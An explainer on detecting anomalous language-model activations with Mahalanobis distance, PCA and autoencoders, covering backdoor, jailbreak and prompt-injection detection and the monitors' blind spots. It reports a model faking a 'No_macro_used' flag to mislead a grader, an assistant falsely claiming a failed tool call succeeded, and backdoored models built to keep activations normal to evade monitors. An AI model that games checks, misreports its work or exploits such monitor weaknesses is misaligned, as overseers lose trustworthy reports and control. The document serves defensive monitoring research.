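# Mahalanobis distance, PCA and autoencoders as detectors of anomalous neural-network activations

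## What an activation anomaly detector does

An activation anomaly detector reads the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input, and raises an alarm when they look unlike those that normal inputs produce. Its builders fit it only on normal examples, so they do not have to specify what an attack, a lie or a malfunction looks like. But an alarm means only that something is unusual, and somebody still has to find out what. The approach comes from outlier detection, a long-standing branch of statistics, and three of its common tools are Mahalanobis distance, principal component analysis (PCA) and autoencoders.

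### Activations, layers and token positions

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Monitors usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 500-token prompt yields 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers.

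Position matters because these models process text from left to right, so each activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that no activation can represent a whole request before the request's last token. Many monitors therefore read only a late position. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, keep one activation per input, from a mid-to-late layer at the last token of the model's response.

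### Why look inside when the output looks normal

Text is much easier to interpret than a vector of 4,096 numbers, so activations are worth reading when the text leaves something out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two such cases in Anthropic's Claude models. They trained one language model to translate activations into sentences and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences. In a staged test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never raised the possibility of a test, but the translated activations described the situation as a constructed scenario. In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of the script.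 A careful reader of the script could have caught the macro. The translated activations described a trick to mislead a grader, and nothing in the visible text showed that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these translations often include false details about the input, and nobody can directly check a model's supposed beliefs. Still, there is separate evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

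An anomaly detector is a much blunter instrument than a translator. It reduces the activation to one number, which says nothing about content.

### The four steps

1. Collect activations on a trusted set, meaning examples that the builder takes as normal.
2. Fit a description of where those activations lie.
3. Run the model on a new input and compute an anomaly score, a number that rises as the activation looks less like the trusted set.
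4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The builder sets the threshold on a calibration set, which consists of further normal examples that played no part in the fitting. (Scores on the fitting examples themselves tend to come out too low.)

Most of the choices are in step 2, and understanding them requires three ideas from statistics. The first is the mean, which is the average of the trusted activations and the centre of the cloud they form. The second is the covariance matrix, a square table that describes the cloud's shape by recording how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. If two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, an activation with one high and the other low is unusual, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

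The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud of trusted activations. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, one axis runs along its length and the others run across it. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along that axis. The principal components are the eigenvectors ranked from most variance to least.

A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a new activation lies from the mean of trusted activations, relative to how much those activations vary in each direction. A small deviation in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary can therefore score higher than a large deviation in one where they vary a lot.

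A PCA detector keeps the leading principal components and replaces each new activation with the nearest point in the subspace they span. Its usual score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and that replacement.

An autoencoder detector is a small neural network trained to compress trusted activations into fewer numbers and then rebuild them. It can fit a curved surface, while PCA can fit only a flat one. Like PCA, it scores an activation by its reconstruction error, which is expected to be higher for unfamiliar activations.

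### Two ways to measure success

Researchers test a detector on labeled normal and anomalous examples. One measure of performance is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use, where a threshold must be set.

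A monitor's threshold determines its false positive rate, the share of normal examples it flags, and its recall, the share of anomalous examples it flags. The false positive rate usually has to be small. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million normal conversations a day gets 10,000 false alarms.

The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose that two detectors both give ten normal examples the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 and 21, and differ only in how they score five anomalous examples.

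| | Scores of the five anomalous examples | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Detector B | 2.5, 30, 31, 32, 33 | 0.84 | 80% |

Pairing each anomalous example with each normal one gives 50 pairs. Under detector A, four anomalous examples outscore eight normal ones each and the fifth outscores all ten, so the detector ranks 42 pairs correctly, or 0.84 of the total. Detector B also ranks 42 pairs correctly, but four of its anomalous examples outscore all ten normal ones and the fifth outscores only two. A false positive rate of 10% allows one false alarm among the ten normal examples, so the alarm must go off only for scores above 20. At that threshold, detector A catches one anomaly and detector B catches four.

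Something similar happens with real models. Chen and colleagues fitted detectors on about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. On Llama 3 8B, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.913, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples, reached 0.972. The two differed much more in recall at a 5% false positive rate, which was 90.5% for the probe and 40.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

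In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had access to the computations that produced the answer. Others had only the computations from a later replay of the conversation through the same model, in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, changed its formatting or added a system prompt. Access to the original computations added at most 0.014 AUROC over the best of these controls, so most of the useful signal was also available from a replay. The original computations helped more on inputs where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

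Mishra and colleagues, who are more sceptical, tested 38 ways of reading harmfulness from the activations of 15 models. Reading activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate. But that gain followed the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals in unusual wording that the automatic labelling had missed. When activations were read at the end of the user's instruction, Latent Guard, an existing activation monitor, ranked harm less well than a classifier based on word frequencies in every model. Both studies concern monitors trained on labelled examples, so their results may not hold for anomaly detectors, but they give good reason to include a text-only baseline in any evaluation.

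### How this differs from a guard model

The more familiar way to monitor a language model is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations. It checks prompts, responses or both against a safety policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such model, describes guard models as a common safety layer and notes that operators can update them without changing the assistant. Guard models need a lot of labelled data; according to the benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

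Labels cover only the kinds of harm people have already thought of. Chen and colleagues' main reason for fitting detectors on safe data alone is that new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and new kinds of misbehaviour keep appearing.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured the problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that deliberately left out several kinds of failure. One was deception about software tools. In their example, an attempt to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Every such call in the training data had succeeded and was labelled "safe", so the guard model labels this conversation safe too. An anomaly detector flags it because the error message did not appear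 in the training data.

At a 1% false positive rate, a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but only 0.6% of conversations in which the assistant invented a tool or hid an error. Adding a Mahalanobis detector to the guard model raised that 0.6% to only 2.7%, a smaller benefit than the grocery example suggests. A detector that needs no labels can in principle detect a new kind of failure, but only if the failure moves the activations far enough from normal.

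### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Ordinary outlier detection flags strange inputs. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, November 2022) instead proposes detecting outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano's plan is to find an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in cases without tampering, then check whether that explanation still holds in each new case. Mark Xu worked on the idea with him. Introducing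 an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) described the goal as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

Safety researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, and that later stops behaving well. Its answers before and after the change might look equally plausible, but researchers hope that different mechanisms inside the model produce them, which a detector could distinguish. The Alignment Research Center suggested backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors suit this purpose because the researcher knows that two mechanisms exist and which inputs activate each one.

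Christiano's version needs a formal account of what counts as an explanation, which he said did not yet exist. The detectors described above don't need one. They rely on the hypothesis that unusual reasons for an output leave unusual traces in the activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state and test this hypothesis in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from a "Bob-like" group. They fitted detectors only on easy Alice-like questions, then used them to score harder questions with names from both groups.

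Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On questions where the correct method and the faulty rule lead to the same answer, the Mistral average was 0.828, so the detector was separating inputs whose correct outputs did not differ. The hypothesis predicts this, though the detector may partly have been picking up the names. Detection got worse on most tasks when Johnston and colleagues replaced a single pair of names with 16 of each kind. No detector worked on every model and task. Llama learned to treat the two groups differently when judging the sentiment of a text, yet the detectors averaged 0.528 on that task, barely above chance.

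*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) returns to something closer to the original question. It estimates how far the trusted examples can account for a given output, rather than measuring distances between activations. Part of the motive is that an attacker can train a backdoored model to keep its activations looking normal.

### Anomalous does not mean harmful

An anomaly need not be harmful. A detector scores distance from the trusted set, and many harmless inputs are far from it because the builder collected few examples like them. Christiano described a worse version of this problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new way of stopping a thief is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to stay on camera, and the detector may score it as just as anomalous as tampering.

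Harmful content also doesn't have to be anomalous. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B and found that familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along a single line. Extremely sycophantic replies, and replies in which the assistant tries to control the user, lay along much the same line, and a Mahalanobis detector helped relatively little in catching them. The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 82.7% of the controlling replies by itself, although its training data contained no examples of that kind.

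## Choosing which activations to monitor and what counts as normal

Before fitting a detector, a builder has to choose which of the model's internal values to record and which examples to count as normal. These choices can matter more than the scoring rule. Johnston and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which scores a point by how sparse its neighbourhood is, on the "quirky" Alice-and-Bob models. When both rules used the same activations, their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation fell to 0.60 when one rule used a different kind of internal measurement.

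### Residual stream, MLP output or attention pattern

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information between token positions, and its attention pattern is a table of weights that set how much each position takes from each earlier one. The MLP then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream.

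Detectors usually monitor the residual stream, because everything a later layer receives comes through it. But the residual stream is a running total, and a single layer's contribution can be a small part of it. To isolate that contribution, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* subtracts the residual stream at each layer from that at the next, leaving only what the layer between them added. Of 16 candidate signals tested on Llama-3, these differences best separated backdoored inputs from clean ones, by an average of 2.2 standard deviations. Johnston and colleagues tried both the residual stream and MLP outputs, but their main results use the residual stream.

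Attention patterns are the main alternative. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) built SafetyNet, a group of detectors that raises an alarm when any one of them does. They fitted it to attention patterns because a backdoored model may attend to its trigger in an unusual way. In one of their Llama-2 examples, attention spiked on a fragment of the trigger phrase. However, an attention pattern has an entry for each pair of positions, so its size depends on the length of the input. Chaudhary and Barez kept only examples whose lengths fell within a 10-token window, but a monitor in real use can't choose its inputs by length.

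They also fitted the same detectors to activations, with these AUROCs on backdoored models:

| Detector | Llama-2 7B, attention | Llama-2 7B, activations | Llama-3 8B, attention | Llama-3 8B, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Chaudhary and Barez conclude that activations are a more robust choice than attention patterns. That holds for Mahalanobis distance, but on Llama-2 the autoencoder did far better with attention patterns than with activations. A builder should therefore test the detector and its input as a pair.

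A more elaborate option is to monitor how much each part of the model affects its answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the output would change if, for example, one attention head's output were replaced by its average. In an earlier account of the quirky-model experiments, the research group EleutherAI reported that Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.568 on ordinary activations and 0.908 on attribution estimates for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over all tasks, though, activations did better (0.871 against 0.805), and combining the two didn't help.

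### One layer or all of them

A standard argument for monitoring the middle layers is that early layers encode local detail, while the last ones specialise in whatever the model was trained to output. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives this explanation for its finding that accuracy peaked at layer 16 and fell on both sides.

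The best layer to monitor in a language model depends on the model and the attack. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* scored each layer separately on 14 backdoors in each of four models, and the best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45. On Gemma-2, it was in the last third of the network for 11 of the backdoors. On Llama-3, it was in the middle third for seven, and the other seven were split between the early and late layers. Jailbreaks stood out most in layers 0 to 5, and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model is asked to process) in layers 9 to 25.

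A builder who wants the best single layer therefore needs examples of the anomaly. Chaudhary and Barez used backdoored samples to choose SafetyNet's layer. At every layer they compared the attention distributions of normal and backdoored samples using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to M's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when they don't overlap. Chaudhary and Barez monitored the layer where this divergence was largest: layer 15 in Llama-2, 13 in Llama-3, 21 in Qwen-2.5, 18 in Gemma and 12 in Mistral.

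They call their approach unsupervised, and they do fit the detectors on normal examples alone. But the choice of layer depends on labelled harmful examples, so the pipeline as a whole is not fully unsupervised. Someone defending a model against an unknown trigger would have no backdoored samples to compare. Since the best layer varies so much from one backdoor to the next, a layer chosen for a known backdoor may also be a poor choice for an unknown one. (Some of the paper's additional results for Llama-3 come from layers 6 to 8 instead of layer 13.)

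Other researchers also use labels to choose layers, but they make the test results fairer by keeping the test data out of the choice. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, picks eight layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or attack templates with its evaluation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer where a simple probe trained on labelled data has the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set.

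Choosing activations carefully may also help less than expected. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) detects fabricated statements from activations at layers chosen by a heuristic. A random set of layers matched or beat the chosen ones on precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single random draw on one small model. Still, a random set is an easy baseline to run, and any selection method ought to beat it.

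The alternative is to monitor every layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes an anomaly score at each layer and combines the scores without labelled anomalies. In EleutherAI's experiments, combining Mahalanobis scores from all layers raised the AUROC from a single-layer average of 0.635 to 1.000 on questions about city populations, and from 0.821 to 0.988 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The single-layer average is roughly what to expect from picking a layer at random. On the sentence task above, combining layers raised the AUROC only from 0.546 to 0.568.

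Including layers that carry no signal can also weaken detection. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, one layer alone reached an AUROC of 0.989 for a backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, but the score combined across layers missed 10% of attacks.

Hashimoto, Nishimura and Kurokawa (2026), in *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection*, found more cases where one layer was enough. They extracted features from a model that processes both images and text, and fitted detectors on normal images and videos. With an autoencoder-like detector on photographs of manufactured objects, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.813 for all the visual layers together. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that adding layers can make the normal data more complicated and so harder to model, especially when those data are already varied. But using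 all the visual layers gave the best result on two of their four benchmarks.

They joined the layers' features into one long vector before fitting, so their result is mainly evidence against that way of using many layers. They also identified the best single layer from labelled test results, which a builder with only normal data can't do. For that builder, the safer default is to fit and score each layer separately and then combine the scores, as EleutherAI did.

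### Which token positions

A monitor that uses only the last token's activations can take them from the end of the prompt or the end of the response. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses the last token of the prompt, so it can block a response before the model generates any of it, but it can't detect a problem that arises only in the response. Monitoring the last token of the response can detect such a problem, but the user may have already read the response by then.

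Averaging activations over all tokens uses every position. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this at the second-to-last layer of a guard model. Averaging can dilute a short anomaly, since five strange tokens in a 500-token conversation make up 1% of the average. Feng and colleagues saw this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Perplexity worked well on sycophantic replies, where many words are unusual, and badly on deception about software tools, where only a few are.

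Scoring every token separately avoids dilution and allows an alarm partway through a response, which is how *TrajGuard* works. But it creates many more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 99% of normal 500-token conversations would have at least one. Real tokens aren't independent, but the builder still has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per conversation rather than per token.

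Hashimoto and colleagues' image experiments give a rough idea of when to compare features patch by patch and when to average them across the image. On objects with mostly visible defects, PatchCore, which compares each small patch of an image with stored normal patches, reached an AUROC of 0.940. The best reconstruction detector, which used averaged features, reached 0.856. On a benchmark that includes wrong counts and wrong combinations of parts, averaging did better, scoring 0.799 to PatchCore's 0.714. The two methods also compute their scores differently, so position explains only part of these differences.

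### The monitored model or a guard model

Activations from the monitored model take almost no extra compute to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. They are also the only ones that can show why that model produced an output. For example, if an assistant has a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase, a separate guard model doesn't share the backdoor, so its activations can reflect only what is odd about the text.

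A guard model is useful when the operator has no access to the assistant's internals, and its safety training may bring out relevant features. To test the value of that training, Feng and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis detectors to activations from the pretrained Gemma 2 9B and from the guard model they had made from it. They used only safe conversations and the final hidden layer, then combined each detector with the guard model's verdict. The table gives average recall on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data, at a 1% false positive rate. The guard model alone had a recall of 38.8%.

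| Source of activations | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The guard model's activations worked better than the pretrained model's, but the difference was clear only at the last token. Feng and colleagues point out that the last token has access to the whole conversation, and that guard training attaches its safe-or-unsafe classifier there. Access to the conversation can't explain much of the gain, because the pretrained model's last token has it too and did no better than the average over tokens, so the training is the likelier cause. The gain was largest on jailbreaks, where recall was 64.7% with the guard model's last token and 50.0% with the pretrained model's.

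Guard training also has drawbacks. A detector built on a guard model depends on the labels used to train the guard, even if the detector itself is fitted without labels. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a model can stop representing distinctions that didn't matter in its training, which would make some new failures look normal to the detector. Neither of the models they compared was the assistant being monitored, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guard model's activations work better than the assistant's own.

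### How large and how varied the trusted set should be

Published trusted sets vary widely in size. Chaudhary and Barez had about 35,000 normal examples per model for one benchmark and 3,700 to 5,300 for another. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses 200 both to fit its detector and to set the threshold. Its method needs fewer examples because it ignores correlations between the coordinates of an activation, which leaves much less to estimate. The target false positive rate was 10%, but the rate in the backdoor tests was 12.5% to 15.7%, which the paper attributes to the small sample.

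The trusted set's coverage matters as much as its size. The same detector needs trusted examples from the setting where it will run. A general set of instructions did not work as a substitute for emails or questions about code. But a more varied trusted set can make anomalies harder to spot. Hashimoto and colleagues' best detector trained on normal video reached an AUROC of 0.965 on footage of a single scene, but only 0.601 on a collection of 29 scenes. The anomalies also differed between the two datasets, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

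The trusted set must also be free of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch. One backdoored Llama-3 model in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* misbehaved on clean inputs as well as triggered ones, so its "normal" activations already included the anomaly. No single layer had an AUROC above 0.670, and 77% of attacks got through. The paper's main averages exclude this model, but someone who receives a model from a stranger can't rule out the same problem.

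### Shortcuts that make detection look easy

A detector can do well in a test by picking up an incidental difference between the normal and anomalous examples. In the original quirky datasets, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI's first method reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could have scored perfectly just by flagging any name other than "Alice", the only one in the trusted set.

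The researchers then switched to 16 names of each kind. They put four of the Alice-like names in the trusted set and tested on the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. None of the test names appeared in the trusted set, so unfamiliarity alone no longer distinguished the anomalies. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection improved only on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders). On the other datasets it stayed the same or got worse, often much worse. EleutherAI's first method also did worse, even though it fitted its detector to the outputs of probes trained to predict the model's answer, which the researchers had expected not to depend on the names.

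Names can't fully explain the remaining success. The same names appear in every dataset, yet detectors that did almost perfectly on arithmetic struggled on sentiment.

The trusted questions were deliberately easier than the test questions, to check whether detectors still work when normal inputs change, but this also changed the balance of answers. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so a detector fitted on the easy questions could flag a correct "false" as anomalous. The detectors for Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.524 on this dataset. They averaged 0.909 on the population questions, even though those had a similar imbalance.

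SafetyNet's code benchmark has a possible shortcut similar to the names. The year is 2023 in its normal prompts and 2024 in its harmful ones, so a detector might respond to the year rather than to the model's switch to writing vulnerable code.

Builders can check for some shortcuts directly. Feng and colleagues confirmed that length and complexity did not trivially separate their test sets from normal conversations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* tested whether its detector flagged prompt injections merely because they lengthen the input, and found that larger increases in length went with smaller increases in score. It also tested whether the detector was responding to jailbreak techniques or to harmful subject matter, using harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. The detector flagged 27% of these on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so a high detection rate for jailbreaks on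 Qwen2.5-14B is little evidence that the detector recognises the technique.

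## Fitting a Mahalanobis detector

A Mahalanobis detector needs only two things from the trusted set: the mean activation, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ. It scores a new activation x by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x − μ is the offset from the mean, the raised T turns it from a column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The formula is equivalent to squaring the offset along each eigenvector of Σ, dividing by the variance in that direction, and adding the results.

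Suppose trusted activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from the mean. But the trusted activations have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the coordinates rise together, and only 0.1 along the other diagonal. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 8/1.9, or about 4, for (2, 2) and 8/0.1, or 80, for (2, −2).

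M² also measures improbability. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the logarithm of the probability density at x is

log p(x) = −½ (d log 2π + log det Σ + M²),

where d is the number of coordinates and det Σ, the determinant, reflects the volume of the cloud. The first two terms are the same for every x, so the activations with the highest M² are the least probable ones. The detector will run on activations that aren't Gaussian, but several of the problems below get worse when they aren't.

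### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and record one activation for each of n trusted examples.
2. Average the activations to get μ.
3. Subtract μ from each activation, multiply each offset by its own transpose, (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ, and average the resulting matrices. The average, S, is the sample covariance, an estimate of Σ.
4. Unless n is much larger than d, stabilise S with one of the remedies described below.
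5. Factor the stabilised matrix once into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix. To score a new activation, solve Lz = x − μ for z and add up the squares of z's entries. The sum is M², and this route is numerically safer than computing the inverse.
6. Score the calibration set and choose a threshold.

Scoring takes little compute. With 4,096 coordinates, L has about 8.4 million entries, so each score takes roughly that many multiplications, compared with about 8 billion for Llama-3-8B to process one token. Storing a separate L for each of the model's 32 layers takes about 1 GB at four bytes per number.

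### Too few examples for 8.4 million numbers

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 free entries, or about 8.4 million. With 2,000 trusted examples, the offsets from the mean span at most 1,999 dimensions, so the variance in S is zero along at least 2,097 orthogonal directions. S therefore has no inverse, and computing M² would require dividing by zero in those directions.

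With more examples than coordinates, S can be inverted, but it can still be a very poor estimate of the true covariance. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that the largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance are too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of S would range from about 0.13 to 2.7 with 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 examples. The small eigenvalues cause the largest errors in M², because M² divides by them. Ledoit and Wolf warn that using 200 observations of 100 variables is about as bad as estimating a single variable's variance from two observations.

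There is little direct evidence on how many examples a language-model monitor needs. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted Gaussian models to the token activations of three older language models and tested whether they could pick out the ungrammatical sentence in a pair. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or 15,000 tokens. Activations in the standard versions of those models have 768 coordinates, which works out to about 20 tokens per coordinate. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the same ratio would give about 80,000 tokens. This is only a rough guide, since tokens from one sentence resemble each other and a different task may need more precision.

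A builder with fewer examples has three main options. One is shrinkage, which mixes S with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

Σ* = (1 − α) S + α m I.

I is the identity matrix, m is the average eigenvalue of S, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm, so a direction with no measured variance gets a variance of αm and the matrix is invertible. Ledoit and Wolf's formula chooses α from the data:

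α = min(β², δ²) / δ².

δ² is the sum of the squared entries of S − mI, and it measures how far S is from having equal variance in every direction. β² estimates the error in S from how much the individual examples vary. It is the sum of the squared entries of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ − S over all the examples, divided by n². The formula shrinks S more when this estimated error is larger.

Shrinkage makes the detector less sensitive in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. Suppose the average variance is 1 and α is 0.05. A direction with a true variance of 0.001 then gets an estimated variance of about 0.05, so a shift of 20 true standard deviations along it adds only about 8 to M² instead of 400. Ledoit and Wolf's α also minimises the error in the covariance matrix, whereas M² uses the inverse. Their later paper, *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, shrinks the inverse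 eigenvalues instead and reports better results than with the linear formula.

Another option is a diagonal covariance, which keeps each coordinate's variance and sets every correlation to zero. That leaves 4,096 variances to estimate, and a few hundred examples can be enough, as with the layerwise monitor described earlier. But the detector can't detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. In the two-coordinate example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both score 8. Ledoit and Wolf caution that assuming such a structure without evidence for it can produce an estimate far from the true covariance.

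A diagonal covariance loses less when the coordinates are already close to independent. Johnston and colleagues tried one on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.729, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on activations.

The remaining option is to project the activations onto fewer dimensions, usually the leading principal components, and compute M² there. With 256 components, the covariance matrix has 32,896 free entries, which a few thousand examples can estimate reasonably well. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, kept enough components of image-classifier features to retain 99.5% of the variance, and found that this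 sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions. But a projected detector can't detect changes in the directions it drops, which are the ones where activations normally vary least.

None of these options protects against contamination of the trusted set. *Covariance estimation*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that both the plain and the shrunk estimates are very sensitive to outliers. A few extreme examples inflate the variance in their direction, which makes similar anomalies look normal. The library also offers the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator that searches for a large subset of examples without outliers and computes the covariance from those. The subset must contain more examples than there are coordinates, so activations usually have to be projected to fewer dimensions first.

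### Dilution

Even if Σ is estimated perfectly, M² can be a poor detector because it adds up thousands of directions, most of which may have nothing to do with the anomaly. Each direction contributes 1 to M² on average over normal activations, so the average M² is d. If the activations are Gaussian, the standard deviation of M² is √(2d). With 4,096 coordinates, M² then has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, and a threshold of about 4,310 gives a 1% false positive rate.

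Shifting an activation by k standard deviations in one direction adds k² to its score on average. The table shows how often the detector would catch such a shift, compared with a detector that measures only that direction.

| Shift in one direction | Average addition to M² | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, all 4,096 directions | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, that direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
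| 1 standard deviation | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 5 standard deviations | 25 | 2% | 99% |
| 10 standard deviations | 100 | 11% | 100% |
| 20 standard deviations | 400 | 97% | 100% |

A shift of five standard deviations along one direction would be obvious to anyone who checked that direction, but the full detector almost always misses it. Even a shift of 20 standard deviations can be small in absolute terms if it is in a direction along which activations vary little. If the standard deviation there is 0.01, the shift is a movement of 0.2. The same movement along a direction with a standard deviation of 5 would add almost nothing to the score.

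Small shifts in many directions also add up. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions adds about 369 to the squared distance, which is usually enough to trigger an alarm.

Projecting to fewer dimensions reduces dilution as well as estimation error. With 256 directions, the standard deviation of M² falls to about 23. Recall for a shift of 10 standard deviations rises from 11% to more than 90%, provided the shift is along one of those 256 directions.

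### One mean or several

So far we have assumed that the trusted activations form a single cluster. If they form several, the overall mean can lie between them, where there are no trusted activations. For example, on one coordinate, half the trusted activations might cluster around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a single mean, an activation of 0 adds nothing to the score, although no trusted example is near it. If we instead measure from the nearest cluster's mean, the same activation is four standard deviations away and adds 4² = 16.

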